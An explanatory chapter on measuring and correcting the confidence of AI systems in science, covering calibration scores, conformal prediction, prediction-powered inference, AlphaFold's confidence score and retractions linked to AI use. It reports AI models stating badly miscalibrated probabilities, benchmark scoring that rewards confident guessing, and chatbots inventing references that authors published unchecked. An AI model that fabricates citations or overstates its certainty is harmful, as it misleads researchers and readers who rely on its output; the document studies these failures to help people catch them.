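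Agreement between different AI systems can also make a claim seem more certain than it is. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 combinations of AI model and agent program predict how experiments would rank by their measured results, for example which additive gave a chemical reaction the highest yield. The best combination had an average rank correlation of 0.478 with the measurements on the public tasks, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 a random one. The agents' rankings correlated at 0.52 with one another but only at 0.33 with the measurements, because the agents relied on the same rules of thumb.

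### How to compute the calibration error

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that began in August 2026. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model was to include only conjectures it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each in advance. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was unclear. Over about three weeks, the model settled 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs checked in Lean.

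| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each by the number of cases in its group:

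ECE = (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87 ≈ 51.3 points

The result depends on how the researchers choose the groups, and the top group here contains a single conjecture. Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, which needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

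Answering 10% every time would have scored about 0.093, far better than the model, but it would not have helped a mathematician choose what to work on. The model's probabilities did help. A randomly chosen settled conjecture had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsettled one 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.71), compared with 50% by chance. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, or 24%, and 5 of the other 70, or 7%.

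Some of the overconfidence probably comes from how the problems were selected. A model that picks the problems it rates most highly tends to pick ones whose chances of success it has overestimated, as people do when they choose the most promising of many projects. Khaitan and colleagues measured confidence in solving a problem, not confidence that a finished claim is true.

### Recent measurements on scientific questions

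Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models directly how likely hypotheses were to be true. Most of the researchers were at Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos. They built the test from published data on gene activity, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to traits. A typical hypothesis was that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The models gave a probability after seeing up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis.

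Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three times out of four. But their probabilities were too low, and by Brier score they did no better than a forecaster who always answered 50%. Igoe and colleagues had arranged for half the hypotheses to be true. In many fields most hypotheses fail, so a low starting probability may be sensible there and still count as underconfidence in this test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

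Other 2026 studies used similar methods on other questions. In *rTaste* (2026), for example, AI agents designed small experiments, registered a possible result in advance and forecast whether it would occur. The table compares the Brier scores from all these studies with the score of a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen.

| Forecast | Models | Brier score | Overall rate only | Direction of error |
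|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling an open conjecture (Khaitan and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 0.351 | 0.093 | Far too confident |
| Truth of a biological hypothesis (Igoe and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | No better than 0.25 | 0.25 | Too low |
| Result of the agent's own experiment (*rTaste*) | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and others | 0.192 | 0.240 | GPT-6 models too high, Claude models too low |
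| Completion of a cancer trial (*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*) | GPT-5.5, a Claude and a Gemini model | 0.101 to 0.130 | 0.193 | Too low |

Some of the success on cancer trials may be because the outcomes were in the models' training data, a problem the study set out to audit. The errors in the table go in both directions, so no general rule such as "subtract 20 points" would correct AI confidence. Calibration also differs between models on the same questions. On questions that agents answered by searching, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's accuracy was closer to its stated confidence.

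A laboratory can instead fit a correction for its own model and its own kind of question. Platt scaling, a common method, uses cases with known answers to fit a smooth curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. It improved DeepSeek's score on the cancer trials from 0.223, which was worse than predicting the overall rate for every trial, to 0.148. Platt scaling can't correct how a model ranks its claims, because claims with the same stated confidence all get the same corrected confidence.

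*SciPredict* tested whether models could predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and their stated confidence didn't help rank their predictions, because accuracy was about 20% at every confidence level. Human experts were also right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without the experiment to about 80% on those they considered easy to predict. The models also did better on the questions that the experts rated as predictable, but their own ratings didn't reflect this. These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have ranked their answers usefully by confidence on other tasks.

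A plausible explanation also doesn't mean that a forecast is reliable. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that GPT-5.4 could pick which of four methods was behind a future advance 79% of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "no".

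In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine-learning system. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time. Someone acting on its predictions should reduce them by about a fifth, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that models underestimate the size of changes. Their evidence is that its predictions averaged 0.61 when the true change was 1 unit. A user needs the reverse, the average true change for a given prediction. The slopes of these two relationships multiply to R², the share of variation explained, which was 0.49, so a prediction of 1 went with an actual change of about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8.

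The ranges an AI system gives can be less reliable than single numbers. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict a range for the performance of programs that infer cause and effect from data. The models' ranges contained the true average in 15.9% of 1,664 cases, while random ranges contained it in 36.5%. Only Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.4%, beat the random ranges.

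All these figures also depend on the answer key being right. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia entry on a benchmark of expert questions, reports that an outside investigation suspected errors in about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers. Scale AI computes a calibration error for that benchmark from the models' stated confidence. If a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and 95 are right, but the key wrongly rejects 10 of the correct ones, the model will seem overconfident by 10 points.

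### Why training can reward confident guessing

In 2025 Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that the tests developers use encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions without guessing. One declines to answer the other 300 and scores 700. The other guesses, gets 60 of them right and scores 760, but also confidently gives 240 false answers. A developer who trains and selects models by this score will prefer the one that guesses.

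Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the threshold is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 75% chance of being right is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, the same as not answering, and a less likely answer loses points on average. They also argue that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. The model can't work out an arbitrary fact that appears only once in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday, because the fact follows no pattern.

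Scoring the stated probability itself is another way to remove the incentive. If a claim is true with probability *q* and the model states *p*, its Brier penalty averages

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% costs 0.21 and stating 100% costs 0.30. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model with this penalty on biological hypotheses. Its probabilities became much better calibrated than those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the trained model extracted about 2.5 times as much information per experiment when it chose which experiment to run next.

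When a model was trained on two of three kinds of biological data and tested on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. A model trained this way may therefore give sensible probabilities on average in an unfamiliar field but be unable to tell good hypotheses from bad.

### Treating a classification as a measurement

Metrologists have started to work out what a complete statement of uncertainty would be for a system that sorts things into categories. Their standard vocabulary leaves a gap for properties without magnitude. A length can be uncertain by 2 millimetres, but no such distance separates "scarred" tissue from "inflamed" tissue. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, propose that the system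 should give a probability for every category. These probabilities describe uncertainty about a category as a bell curve describes uncertainty about a length.

A single confidence figure loses part of this information. Suppose a system classifies two kidney samples as scarred, inflamed or healthy:

| Sample | Scarred | Inflamed | Healthy | Confidence | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
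| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.61 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.86 |

Both samples get the answer "scarred" with 60% confidence, but the system has ruled out healthy tissue only in sample A, which may decide whether the patient needs treatment. Entropy, divided here by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1, reflects this difference. Later calculations can also use the full list of probabilities. An estimate of how many patients need a drug, for example, can count sample B as 0.8 of a diseased patient instead of as one scarred patient.

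Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty:

- errors in the training data, including wrong labels
- categories that the available inputs can't fully separate
- the choice of one type of model over another
- the values the model learned for its internal settings
- errors in the new data it has to classify

One of their two case studies classifies land cover from satellite readings and explicitly models four of the five sources of uncertainty. The other uses a neural network to detect an irregular heartbeat from the light sensor in a wearable device. Switching off random parts of the network shows how much the answer varies, which captures uncertainty from the data and the model but doesn't separate the sources. Asking a chatbot the same question ten times covers even less, because the training data and the model are the same each time.

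Entropy calculated from inaccurate probabilities is a poor measure of uncertainty, so someone still has to check the probabilities against known cases. Thompson and Desai (2026), also at the National Physical Laboratory, extend the ECE to check the whole list of probabilities in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*. They count how often the true category was the system's first choice, second choice and so on, and compare these frequencies with the probabilities it gave to each rank. So far they have tested the method only on simulated predictions.

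### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction can turn any score, even a badly calibrated one, into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Suppose an AI system assigns probabilities to four mechanisms by which a compound might act on cells, and a laboratory has 99 compounds whose mechanism it knows. For each compound, the laboratory subtracts from 1 the probability that the system gave to the true mechanism, so a high result means that the system thought the true mechanism unlikely.

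If the laboratory is willing to miss the truth 10% of the time, it sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cutoff. Say this is 0.82. For a new compound, it reports every mechanism with a score of 0.82 or less, which means a probability of at least 18%. If the system gives the four mechanisms 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the laboratory reports the first two.

The 90th smallest is the right cutoff because the new compound's true mechanism also has a score, which makes 100 scores. If the new compound resembles the reference compounds, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the cutoff is at least 90%. In general, with *n* reference cases and an error allowance of α, the cutoff's rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With only eight reference cases and a 10% allowance, the rank is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the laboratory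 has to report every possible answer.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its lists are longer. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a small model that makes research decisions, such as whether a claim has enough evidence. The model's lists contained the benchmark's answer 97.1% of the time and averaged 1.5 options. A version that saw the question but not the state of the project needed about 3.6 options for similar coverage. Zeng and colleagues generated the benchmark's answers from fixed rules, so the coverage measures agreement with those rules. On 60 cases from an earlier version of the benchmark, an independent model agreed with the rules only 15 times.

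Coverage can fail in practice for two reasons. First, the new cases may not resemble the reference cases, for instance because the laboratory has moved on to another family of compounds. Second, the 90% is an average over all cases. If coverage is 95% for nine tenths of the compounds and 45% for a rare family that makes up the rest, the average is still 90%. A chemist who studies only the rare family will get a set without the true mechanism 55% of the time.

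The cutoff also depends on the particular reference cases, so another laboratory that repeated the procedure with its own 99 compounds would get a slightly different cutoff. Any one laboratory's coverage of its future compounds will usually be between 83% and 95%, and more reference cases narrow that range.

The same method works for numbers, such as those Venkatesh and colleagues asked for. The score is then the distance between each prediction and the true value, and the cutoff becomes the margin around every new prediction. If the margin is too wide to be useful, the user can see that.

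### Correcting AI labels with a small checked sample

Researchers often need to know only how an AI system's errors affect a total, not which answers are wrong. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines many AI labels with a few checked ones. Suppose a team wants to know what share of 10,000 patient reports mention dizziness. The AI system flags 30% of them, and people then read a random sample of 500. The AI alone flagged 7% of the sample and people alone flagged 3%, so the AI overcounts by about 4 points and the corrected estimate is 26%.

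The margin of error depends on two variances. The AI's 30% share has a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000 = 0.000021. The correction is based on 500 differences, each +1, −1 or 0, and has a variance of (0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04²) / 500 ≈ 0.000197. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 1.48 points, which gives a 95% margin of 2.9 points. The 500 checked reports alone would give the same 26% estimate, but with a margin of 3.8 points. People would have had to read about 880 reports to get a 2.9-point margin without the AI.

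The uncorrected AI figure, 30% give or take 0.9 points, would have looked the most precise, but it would have been wrong. The method is precise because the AI agrees with people on most reports, and accurate because the sample is random. If the team had checked only reports that were easy for the AI, the correction would have been too small. The method also treats the human readings as correct, so any error they share with the AI stays in the estimate.

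An inaccurate AI labeller can make the estimate less precise than using no AI. If only the AI had flagged 20% of the sample and only people had flagged another 16%, the overcount would still be 4 points, but the margin of error would grow to 5.3 points. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the AI's labels less weight when they don't improve the estimate.

The correction also has to be for the quantity the researcher is estimating. Yang and Wang simulated labellers that missed bad reactions mostly in treated patients or mostly in untreated ones. These labellers distorted the estimated effect of a drug more than their accuracy would lead a researcher to expect. Correcting the total number of reactions wouldn't fix that. The researcher would have to compute the drug's effect in the checked sample twice, once from the AI's labels and once from the human ones, and use the difference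 as the correction.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold2 is probably the scientific AI system whose confidence researchers have tested most widely. For each amino acid in a protein, it gives a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, which is its prediction of another score, the lDDT. The lDDT measures how closely the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure match those in the experimental one. Users commonly treat pLDDT scores above 90 as very high confidence and those below 50 as very low, but a pLDDT of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

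John Jumper and colleagues, who introduced AlphaFold2 in 2021, checked these forecasts against 10,795 protein chains whose structures had become public after the system's training data ended. The best straight line through the results was

actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

When AlphaFold2 forecast a score of 90 for its own accuracy, the actual score averaged about 88.6. Its forecasts therefore needed little correction on average, although the actual scores of individual proteins varied around that average. AlphaFold2 could learn to predict its own errors because biologists had already determined a very large number of structures, all in the same form. Most AI research systems lack these advantages.

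A system can be well calibrated on average and still make serious errors with high confidence. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with the raw experimental maps from X-ray crystallography. Many matched very closely, but about 10% of the predictions in the highest confidence range contained substantial errors that made those parts unsuitable for detailed work such as drug design. AlphaFold doesn't account for other molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating its predictions as very useful hypotheses.

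AlphaFold's confidence score describes the structure around each amino acid, so two halves of a protein can both score above 90 while the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold supplies a separate estimate of that error. A low score doesn't always mean that the system failed, because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

### Testing an open-ended hypothesis

None of these methods works for a new, open-ended hypothesis such as "this enzyme drives kidney scarring". Conformal prediction needs a list of possible answers, prediction-powered inference needs a sample that people can label, and AlphaFold's score needs thousands of solved structures. A system can state a probability for the hypothesis, but checking whether that probability is calibrated requires many similar hypotheses already known to be true or false.

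One reply is to stop relying on the system's confidence and control errors in the testing process instead. In 2025 Kexin Huang and colleagues presented POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to prove their hypotheses false. POPPER's AI agents work out what should be measurable if a broad hypothesis is true, then test these predictions one at a time on existing data or in new experiments. For example, if the enzyme drives scarring, scarred kidneys should contain more of it, and people with a gene variant that weakens it should have less scarring.

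Repeating tests until something turns up will normally produce false alarms, as in the example where 20 analyses of a useless drug had a 64% chance of showing at least one effect. POPPER avoids this by converting each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 20.

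The reasoning is the same as for a fair bet. Someone who starts with £1 and keeps staking the whole sum on fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long they play. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5%, even if the agents decide after each result whether to run another test.

A p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect, can be converted into an e-value with the formula 0.5/√*p*. Suppose the agents run four tests of the enzyme hypothesis:

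| Test | p-value | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme level in scarred kidneys | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Activity in cultured cells | 0.25 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gene variant in patients | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Blocking the enzyme in mice | 0.05 | 2.2 | 28.0 |

The product of the e-values passes 20 only after the fourth test, although the first test alone would have counted as significant. Weak results reduce the product. For example, a p-value of 0.8 becomes an e-value of about 0.56. Unsuccessful tests therefore count against the hypothesis, and the agents can't leave them out.

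Huang and colleagues tried POPPER in six fields, including biology, economics and sociology, and reported that it kept false alarms under control. On complex biological hypotheses it performed about as well as human scientists in a tenth of the time.

The 5% limit holds only if every p-value is valid and every test bears on the hypothesis. If the agents compare scarred kidneys from old patients with healthy ones from young patients, the enzyme may differ because of age, and the formula will count that difference as strong evidence for the hypothesis. If two tests reuse the same patients, multiplying their e-values counts the same chance result twice. The share of accepted hypotheses that are true also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with, so it need not be 95%. A laboratory can check whether the limit holds for its own agents by running them on shuffled data,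 where they should accept no more than about one hypothesis in 20.

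## What retracted papers show about missing checks

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually publishes a notice explaining why, which often makes clear which check would have caught the problem. A retraction means that the editors no longer stand behind the paper. Journals can also issue a correction, which changes only part of a paper, or an expression of concern, which warns readers about doubts the editors haven't yet resolved. Critics may dispute a paper without the journal taking any action.

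The cases below include papers whose authors used chatbots for writing and papers that used machine learning to analyse data.

| Case | What went wrong | Journal's response | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on brain ageing, fertility and medical ethics | Authors didn't verify references, some of which didn't exist | Retraction | Reference check |
| Microbes in tumours | Data processing created the pattern that machine learning then found | Retraction | Null test |
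| Autism and children's faces | Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses in the training images | Retractions and expressions of concern | Data audit |
| A-Lab's new materials | Some identifications were uncertain, and the paper overstated novelty | Correction | Error rate for the identifications, literature search for the novelty |

### Invented references

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a commentary by two Israeli researchers on immune tissue around the ageing brain in September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026. The journalists 李 and 梅 (2026) summarise the retraction notice in *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了*. The researchers gave Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers, the numbers that a large medical database assigns to papers, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references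 couldn't be found in public databases. They had also made a figure with AI, which broke the journal's rules.

Looking up each number in PubMed would have produced the right reference. Ordinary reference software does this lookup, but a language model can write references from memory, as two of the systems in Google's audit did.

In the Hong Kong case, a paper on forty years of falling fertility appeared in *China Population and Development Studies* in October 2025. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The journal at first stood by the paper. A University of Hong Kong investigation then confirmed that AI had generated some of the references, and RTHK (2025), the city's public broadcaster, reported that the journal retracted the paper on 15 December. The corresponding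 author, Paul Yip, stepped down as an associate dean.

In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on AI in the drug industry. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that the author used generative AI "to identify and understand referenced sources" and didn't adequately verify them. It also cites evidence of peer review manipulation. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) reports that the sole author was at secondary school, and that the publisher declined to explain the manipulation.

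Editors have also published fake references. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom that the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* had written for their own journal. The editors couldn't explain how the fake references got into it, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

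People disagree about whether journals should retract every paper that contains an invented reference. In a commentary in *The Lancet*, Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued that they should, and that authors are responsible for such references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, whose research prompted the commentary, recommend corrections or retractions where the fake references compromise a paper's conclusions. Their rule suits papers that analyse their own data, because a count of births may be right even if the introduction cites a paper that doesn't exist. The two rules have much the same effect on a commentary or an ethics paper, since most of its evidence is in the references. Bauchner's rule is simpler to apply, though, and an author who didn't open the references may not have checked the analysis either.

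Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, used an automated system to examine almost 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023 for fabricated references, which they define as references whose titles match no existing publication. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise in about three years.

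The true figures are probably higher, because the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that this excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references. Fabricated references are less likely than real ones to have an identifier, so the excluded group may contain a larger share of them.

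Reference checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a program catches every invented reference but also flags one genuine reference in 1,000, perhaps because the author abbreviated the title. Among 10,000 papers with 50 references each, about 36 would contain an invented reference at the early 2026 rate. The program would also flag about 490 papers that contain none, so only about 7% of the flagged papers would have an invented reference. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences. A journal can also have a person look up each flagged reference, which takes a minute or two, so even a program with many false alarms is useful as long as nobody rejects a paper because of a flag alone.

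### A signal that the analysis created

In March 2020 *Nature* published a study by Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues that reported traces of microbes in tumours and used them to tell cancers apart. Using 17,625 samples from a public collection of cancer data, they reported a distinctive mix of microbes in 32 of 33 cancer types, and accuracy of 95% to 100% for most of their machine-learning models. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, traced the result to two errors.

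The first error occurred when Poore's team counted microbes:

1. A sequencing machine reads a sample's DNA as millions of short fragments, called reads. In a tumour, nearly all of them are human.
2. A program matches the reads to the human genome, and the team kept those that failed to match. Matching is imperfect, so this left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked.
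3. The team then compared the leftover reads with a database of nearly 60,000 microbial genomes. Many of these were unfinished drafts that contained stretches of human DNA labelled as bacterial.
4. The database didn't include the human genome, so a human read that matched one of those stretches counted as a bacterium.

In one bladder tumour, the study had counted 327,985 reads from *Streptococcus*, while Gihawi and colleagues found one. To show the cause, they compared that tumour's leftover reads with a database of *Streptococcus* genomes alone and got about 1.43 million matches. After they added the human genome to the database, 10,792 matches remained.

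The second error gave the models their accuracy. Samples from different laboratories differ for reasons unrelated to cancer, such as equipment, so researchers normalise the counts to remove these differences. Some methods take the cancer type as an input to avoid removing real differences between cancers as well. In this study, normalisation added information about the cancer type to the counts.

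The clearest example is a virus that infects shrimp. None of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer, contained a single read from it, but normalisation turned 71 of these zeros into exactly 3.078874655. Nearly all the other samples had also started at zero, but only 77 of them had a value that low after normalisation. A model could therefore identify 90% of these cancers from the virus's normalised value, and the virus had more weight in the model than any other microbe.

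Gihawi and colleagues then ran what was effectively a null test. They selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the data contained no information about cancer. They replaced the zeros with the study's normalised values and trained new models using the original code. The typical model correctly identified 94% of the samples of its cancer type and 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the published ones.

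A null test has to go through the whole analysis, including steps that look like routine cleaning. Gihawi and colleagues suspect that the cancer labels leaked into the data during normalisation, but couldn't establish exactly how. If they are right, shuffling the labels after normalisation would have reduced the models to guessing, and the study would have seemed sound. Shuffling them beforehand would have attached the artificial values to the shuffled groups, and the models would have predicted those meaningless labels too. Testing the models on held-back samples wouldn't have helped, because normalisation had added artificial values to those samples as well.

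Detecting the counting error requires a different control, because bacterial counts can be far too high whether or not a model uses them to make predictions. A sample containing only human DNA would have revealed the error, since its bacterial count should be zero.

Poore and Knight's group published a paper in February 2024 arguing that new analyses confirmed the original conclusion. *Nature* sent the criticism and the reply to expert reviewers, and retracted the study in June 2024 because its conclusions no longer had support. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports that all the authors agreed to the retraction. But Knight still said that the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. The retraction established that this analysis didn't support those conclusions,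 but it left open whether some cancers have characteristic microbes.

By then, other papers had cited the study 610 times, and more than a dozen had reused its data. One of these predicted patients' survival and drug response from tumour microbes. After the *Nature* retraction, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin repeated their analysis with updated methods, couldn't reproduce their results, and withdrew the paper, as they explain in *Retraction Note*. Checks on each later paper alone could easily have missed the problem, because the fault was in the data they reused.

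### Training data that nobody had checked

In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, collected more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces from websites, including sites about autism. Half were labelled autistic and half not. He posted them on Kaggle, a site for sharing machine-learning data, and researchers then trained neural networks to distinguish the two groups.

Nobody knows who the children in the pictures are, so nobody can confirm whether any of them has autism. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, said in The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* that she downloaded the images and was "completely horrified". The photographs also vary in lighting, angle and expression, and the children's families probably never agreed to this use.

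In late 2025 the publisher Springer Nature decided to retract 38 publications that relied on the images. Medical Brief later reported that nearly all of these retractions were complete, and that the engineering organisation IEEE had put expressions of concern on 25 more articles. *PLOS One* retracted papers in December 2025, and in one of the notices, *Retraction* (2025), the authors reply that they had relied on standard practice in computer science. Further retractions followed in 2026. The retractions were partly about consent, so not all of them mean that the results were found to be wrong.

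The usual checks on a model wouldn't have caught this. A network could have learned to recognise the type of website a photograph came from, and it would then also do well on held-back photographs from the same websites. A null test with shuffled labels would have found no problem, because the network would have lost its accuracy. The error rate would have measured only how well the network reproduced Piosenka's labels. Someone had to check where the labels came from, which the dataset's description explained.

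Testing the network on children with a clinical diagnosis would also have exposed the problem if the photographs of both groups came from the same place, but that is much more work than reading the description.

### A disputed discovery and a correction

A-Lab is a laboratory where robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic compounds while software plans the experiments and interprets the results. Its developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, 2023). The abstract, as reproduced by the literature service QxMD, reports that A-Lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days.

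A-Lab identifies a product by shining X-rays through the powder and comparing the resulting pattern with the one it expects. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists reviewed the published patterns in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One of their main objections was about disorder. A prediction may place two metals in separate, regular positions in a crystal when the real powder has them mixed at random. The two arrangements can give very similar patterns, and the disordered one may be a known compound.

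*Nature* resolved the dispute with a correction in 2026. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed that work. The new analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team removed another compound because the platform's training data had mistakenly included it. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

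The paper was corrected rather than retracted, and it still stands as a report of a laboratory that made most of the compounds it claimed to have made. But the critics had a point about novelty, and the corrected paper makes a weaker claim.

The two complaints concern different types of claim. "This powder is compound X" can be checked by hand, and manual checks confirmed 90% of these identifications, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 96%. This gives something like an error rate, assuming that the 40 compounds are typical of what A-Lab would make. It covers only reported successes, so it doesn't show whether the laboratory overlooked compounds it had made. "Nobody has made this compound before" is a claim about the literature, which X-ray data can't establish. It needed the kind of search that would also have prevented the mistake over GPT-5 and the Erdős problems.

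### Why retractions are a poor measure of AI's reliability

Retractions alone don't show how often using AI leads to a failed paper. Nobody has counted the sound papers whose authors used AI in the same way, and many authors don't disclose that they used it. A hundred retractions would be alarming out of 1,000 papers involving similar AI use, but reassuring out of a million.

In a rare case where the total number of papers is known, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, describing progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three within a day because of errors. That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the error rate could be higher because mathematicians may not have read them all carefully by then. If they had read only 50, three errors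 would be 6% of those they read. The withdrawals show that people found errors quickly, but a fair estimate of the error rate would require checking a random sample.

Retractions also reflect which errors are easy to detect. Suppose that among 1,000 papers, 10 have invented references and 100 have faulty analyses. If journals catch half of the first group and 1% of the second, they will retract five papers for invented references and one for faulty analysis. Invented references would account for 83% of retractions but only 9% of the faulty papers. The real cases fit this pattern. The Hong Kong paper was retracted after two months, the PNAS commentary after nine, and the cancer study after more than four years.

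Even easily detected errors usually stay in print. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers that Topaz's audit identified, so only about 45 had led to a correction, retraction or other response. Someone who estimated the problem from publishers' notices would have found about one in 60 of these papers.

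People also cause many of the failures. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers, and deliberate misconduct as possible sources of invented references, alongside careless use of AI. An invented reference gets into print only if a model or a person produces it, the author doesn't check it, and the reviewers miss it. If a model invents references in 10% of manuscripts, authors miss half of those cases, and reviewers miss 90% of those that remain, then 4.5% of papers will contain one. A model that invents references in 50% of manuscripts would lead to the same 4.5% if authors missed only one case in ten and reviewers still missed 90% of those. We can't tell from the published rate which of these is happening.

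Retractions are more useful for finding missing checks than for estimating how often AI is wrong. One clear case is enough to show that a null test was needed, even if such cases are rare.

### What journals now require

Journals commonly hold authors responsible for whatever AI contributes. 李 and 梅 report that PNAS requires authors to verify the accuracy of AI-generated content and forbids them to use AI image generators unless the software is itself being studied. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* expects authors to declare their use of AI, and in its notice the journal blamed undeclared use "with inadequate oversight by the author".

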